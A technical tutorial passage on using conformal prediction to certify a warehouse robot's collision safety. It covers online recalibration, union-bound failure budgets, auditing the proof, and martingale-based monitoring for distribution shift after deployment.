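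Online recalibration is harder for the detector because, when it fails to detect a person, the program may have no data that contradicts the prediction set and so records no miss. The limit on the miss count then applies only to recorded misses, which may not include the dangerous ones. Recalibrating a detector online therefore requires a second source of truth, such as a laser scanner or a human.

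Human feedback is usually intermittent, and *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) studies robots that learn a task from such feedback. Its method, ConformalDAgger, widens the robot's uncertainty intervals after errors and asks for help when the intervals become too wide. When a person switched from wiping a whiteboard in straight lines to wiping it in a zigzag, the robot increased its requests to about 35 time steps of feedback. It asked less often when the person kept to straight lines.

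If the program observes the truth with a known probability p at each step, it can update only when it does, using a step size of γ/p. The update is then correct on average, provided that the chance of an observation doesn't depend on whether the set missed. For α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the expected number of misses in 1,000 steps is at most 120 + 1/p, or 130 when p = 0.1. A given run is no longer certain to stay within this bound, because the program may by chance observe nothing for a long time, and the level doesn't change while the sets keep missing.

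The proviso is likely to fail in the corridor as well, because people vanish behind shelves just when they are hardest to predict. The program can restore the hard limit by counting every unobserved step as a miss, unless it used the full set on that step. But if the camera loses people in 30% of steps, these misses soon use up a 10% allowance, and the robot has to use the full set about two thirds of the time.

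### Choose the step size

A larger γ tightens the limit, but makes the sets less stable. The table assumes α = α₁ = 0.1.

| γ | Most misses in 50 steps | Most misses in 1,000 steps | Level after one miss | Consecutive misses before the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 26 | 121 | 0.0955 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 11 | 106 | 0.082 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 103 | 0.055 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 102 | 0.01 | 2 |

At γ = 0.1, a single miss moves the program from a 90% set to a 99% set, and a second miss stops the robot for eight steps. At γ = 0.005, a miss barely affects the robot, but the guaranteed limit on misses over a short run is almost too loose to be useful. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable in their data while still letting it adapt. Their theory suggests a larger γ where conditions change faster.

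The intermittent version has the same trade-off. In a test on Amazon's share price with one price in ten observed, increasing the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1 raised coverage from 69.0% to 87.6% and then 90.3%, but it also widened the intervals from an average of 9.4 to 16.9 and then 47.5. The last increase added less than three percentage points of coverage and nearly tripled the average width.

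## Write out and audit a complete argument

The operator has to prove that the probability of the robot touching anyone during a run is at most 0.05. The requirement applies only while the robot is moving. For now, suppose that people ignore the robot and that the detector works equally well from anywhere in the corridor. The 1,000 recorded runs are independent, and each lasts the full 50 steps.

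Two events can break the proof:

- Detector miss: at some step, a person stands outside every region in the detector's prediction set.
- Predictor miss: at some step, a person whom the detector has found ends up farther from the forecast position than the threshold allows.

Each component gets one score per run, which is its largest error over all steps and people. The predictor always uses the detector's raw list of candidates, so its scores don't depend on the detector's threshold.

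### The budget for a single run

| Event | Distribution | What is random | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector miss during the run | Runs like the recorded ones | The calibration runs and the new run | 0.025 |
| A predictor miss during the run | Runs like the recorded ones | The calibration runs and the new run | 0.025 |
| Contact while moving, although neither component missed | None | Nothing, because the planner's proof covers all behaviour | 0 |
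| Total | | | 0.05 |

Since 1001 × 0.975 = 975.975, each threshold is the 976th smallest whole-run score. A new run exceeds each threshold with probability at most 25/1001, so it exceeds at least one with probability at most 50/1001, just under 0.05, even if the misses are dependent. If the operator used one threshold for the larger of the two scaled scores, it would be the 951st smallest of those larger scores.

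In the union-bound logic, recording, calibrating and running have to form one random command here, because each 0.025 is an average over all three.

### The budget for 10,000 runs

Reusing one calibration set for many runs requires separate lines for the luck of the calibration draw.

| Event | Distribution | What is random | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's threshold is so low that more than 2% of new runs would contain a miss | Runs like the recorded ones | The calibration runs | 0.01 |
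| The detector's threshold is so low that more than 1% of new runs would contain a miss | Runs like the recorded ones | The calibration runs | 0.01 |
| A predictor miss, with a good threshold | Runs like the recorded ones | The new run | 0.02 |
| A detector miss, with a good threshold | Runs like the recorded ones | The new run | 0.01 |
| Contact while moving, although neither component missed | None | Nothing | 0 |
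| Total | | | 0.05 |

With probability at least 0.98 over the calibration draw, a new run therefore fails with probability at most 0.03. Adding the 0.02 probability of a bad draw gives an overall failure probability of at most 0.05.

The ranks come from the binomial condition, which here requires a tail probability of at most 0.01.

| Component | α | Rank k | Runs above the threshold | Binomial tail | Tail if k were one lower |
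|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.02 | 991 | 9 | 0.0047 | 0.0102 |
| Detector | 0.01 | 998 | 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0101 |

Both ranks are the lowest that qualify. Because ranks are whole numbers, the actual chance of a bad draw is at most 0.0074, not 0.02. The overall bound is therefore about 0.037, which leaves the operator some allowance.

Averaged over calibration sets, the same two thresholds give a tighter bound of 10/1001 + 3/1001, or 1.3%.

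The marginal budget suits one calibration followed by one run. For 10,000 runs on one calibration set, the operator should use the second budget, which allows an expected 300 runs with a miss unless the calibration draw was bad. With the 976th score as the threshold, one calibration set in twenty would give the predictor a miss rate above about 3.4%, and that rate would apply to all 10,000 runs.

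The extra confidence makes the prediction sets larger. Only nine recorded runs may exceed the predictor's threshold and only two may exceed the detector's, whereas the marginal budget allows 24 for each.

### When people react to the robot

Now suppose people do respond to the robot. The planner's line still holds because its proof allows for any behaviour, and the two calibration lines hold because they concern only runs like the recorded ones. The lines for a predictor miss and a detector miss in the new run fail because that run no longer comes from the distribution in their second column. In the marginal budget, both 0.025 lines fail for the same reason. Choosing a higher rank from the old recordings doesn't help, because those recordings don't show how people respond to the new controller.

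To repair the proof, the operator freezes the complete controller, including its thresholds, and collects 1,000 new runs with it. If none of them has a contact, the 95% upper limit on the contact rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

This is a tenth of the composed bound of 0.03. The operator fixed that bound in advance by choosing the error levels, so safe driving would not lower it. Its calculation also treats every miss as a contact and counts a run twice if both components miss. The new limit is calculated from the observed contacts, and with five contacts it would be about 0.01.

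The 0.003 limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because of the randomness in the certification runs, so the failure index is 0.003 + 0.05 = 0.053, which is slightly too high. The operator should choose a smaller δ before the runs begin. With δ = 0.001 and no contacts, the limit is 0.0069 and the failure index is 0.0069 + 0.001 = 0.0079.

### Audit the argument

An auditor can check someone else's proof in order from the data to the final claim, because a mistake in the data makes every later number meaningless.

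1. Check whether anyone used the calibration runs for tuning, for example to choose a score function or the typical error sizes. The symptom is more misses on fresh runs, even though the same controller drove them. At α = 0.02, a thousand fresh runs should contain at most 20 runs with a miss on average, and 30 or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

2. Check that the deployed controller, with its final thresholds, drove the calibration runs. If it didn't, coverage may hold on new recordings of the old controller and fail on recordings of the deployed one. Version numbers in the logs often settle this without a test.

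3. Check that the error level covers all agents, steps and components together. The symptom is that single predictions miss at the promised rate, but far more runs than that contain a miss. Binny and Dixit, for example, take the largest error over a whole run but calibrate each look-ahead distance separately at level ε. If a plan relies on forecasts at H distances at once, the union bound gives Hε, not ε.

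4. Check whether a rule that must hold in every state relies on an average. The symptom is that misses cluster in one branch of the program or one part of the run. In their work on safety filters, Tabbara and colleagues draw one random state from each recorded trajectory, which keeps the scores independent, but they state the resulting coverage for every time step. In a 50-step run with α = 0.06, a predictor could miss every time at three particular steps and still have the right coverage at a random step. Their lemma excludes this only by assuming that the states at deployment are exchangeable with the calibration states.

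5. Check that every loop has a cap and that the calibration runs last as long as the cap allows. The symptoms are deployed runs that outlast the recordings, or a failure bound that would be the same for any number of steps. If the robot takes a 51st step, the budget above has no line for it.

6. Check whether someone has quoted long-run coverage as a probability. The symptom is that nobody can fill in the "what is random" column, or that the bound contains the step size of an online update. "At most 10% of predictions miss in the long run" doesn't provide a cost for the next crossing.

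### Monitor exchangeability after deployment

A correct proof can become outdated when the warehouse hires new staff or moves a shelf. Conformal test martingales can detect such changes. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the method as betting against exchangeability. For the robot, it works as follows:

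1. After each run, compute the whole-run score and compare it with all earlier scores, including those of the 1,000 certification runs. The p-value is the share of scores that are higher than the new one, with ties broken at random. An unusually large error gives a p-value near 0.
2. Start with a capital of 1. Before each run, choose a betting function, which must be non-negative and average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. An example is 1.5 − p.
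3. Multiply the capital by the function's value at the new p-value. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 100.

If all the runs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, so no bet increases the capital on average. By Ville's inequality, which Angelopoulos and colleagues state for this purpose, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. The capital therefore reaches 100 with probability at most 0.01, however long the operator keeps watching. An ordinary test at the 1% level, repeated after every run, would eventually give a false alarm.

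An e-process is a more general tool with the same 1/C limit. It is a non-negative quantity whose expected value under exchangeability is at most 1 no matter when the observer stops. The generalisation matters for raw yes/no data, such as whether each run contained a miss. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that, on such data, a martingale valid for every exchangeable sequence can never rise above its starting value. Conformal martingales avoid this because the bettor sees only the p-values.

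Ramdas and colleagues construct an e-process that works on raw yes/no data. In one simulation, the rate of "yes" rose from 10% to 40% after 5,000 observations. The evidence declined slowly before the change and grew exponentially after it, and by the end it corresponded to a p-value below 10⁻²⁰.

No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. If only the first observation comes from a different distribution, the data contain too little information to detect it. The operator should therefore include the certification runs in the comparison, so that if the distribution changes on the first day of deployment, the test has 1,000 earlier runs to compare against.

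### How long detection takes

Suppose staff habits change, and from then on every run's largest error is above the old median. The p-values now lie between 0 and 0.5, and the bet 1.5 − p increases the capital by about 24% per run. Starting from 1, the capital reaches 100 after about 21 runs.

The delay is much longer if the change comes late. Before the change, the same bet typically loses about 4% of its capital per run, although rare lucky sequences keep the average capital at 1. After 10,000 runs without a change, the capital is typically around e⁻⁴⁵², and recovering from that takes at least another 2,100 runs.

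*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay of an ordinary conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the quiet period. The paper's remedy is to start a new bet at every run with a small share of the initial capital. If the shares add up to at most 1, the total is an e-process and the 1/C limit still holds. If the bet that starts at run k gets a share proportional to k^(−1.1), the alarm in this example comes after about 80 runs instead of 2,100.

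For independent data, the best version of their method has a delay of roughly log T / D after T quiet observations, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old. They also prove that, for late changes, no method can beat this rate in the class of problems they study.

An operator who can accept an occasional false alarm can give every new bet a full capital of 1. With an alarm threshold of γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ runs, and the probability of a false alarm in the first m runs is at most m/γ. A threshold of one million therefore keeps the false-alarm probability over 10,000 runs to at most 1%, though a false alarm will eventually occur.

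### Choose what to monitor

The monitor needs exchangeable scores, just as calibration does, so the robot should provide one score per run, not one per step. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts that extend 96 steps ahead, with a new forecast at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. In simulations without any real change, this overlap raised the number of streams with a false alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59, although the monitor was supposed to raise one in at most 5% of streams. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee when the forecasting model was fixed and correct.

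If the robot adapts its predictor online, the operator should also keep a frozen copy and monitor the copy's errors. Han and colleagues found that their adaptive model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, so monitoring that model's errors did not reveal the change. The frozen model's errors stayed high.

An alarm is evidence of a change, but the change may be harmless. WATCH therefore combines a monitor for the inputs alone with one for the prediction errors. If the inputs shift mildly, WATCH reweights the calibration data instead of raising an alarm. If the errors change and the inputs do not, the relationship between input and outcome has probably changed. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) also uses several monitors on different features to locate a problem. The warehouse operator could monitor the number of people, the detector's scores and the predictor's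 scores separately. With three monitors, an alarm threshold of 300 for each keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 1%.

### What to do on an alarm

The score arrives after a run, so the alarm comes between runs. After an alarm, the program should start no new run and keep the robot parked, which is safe without any prediction. It should not widen the thresholds and continue, because that would create a new controller without a certificate. The automatic responses that Han and colleagues tested sometimes made forecasts worse or acted too often when nothing was wrong.

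Once the engineers have found the cause, they need to recalibrate the components or certify the controller again using only runs recorded after the change, because mixing in older runs would repeat the original problem. The monitor can then restart with a capital of 1, but each restart adds another 0.01 to the probability of a false alarm over the robot's lifetime.

The alarm can't protect the runs between the change and its detection, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the failure rate is acceptable. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (Li and Zhu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for miss rates. Its upper and lower limits on the average miss probability so far hold at all times simultaneously and don't require exchangeability. A method passes only if the upper limit is below the tolerated rate. If the tolerated rate lies between the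 two limits, the result is inconclusive.

Determining whether the true rate exceeds the tolerated rate can take a long time, because halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. Even then, the result applies to the average over past predictions and gives no bound for the next run.
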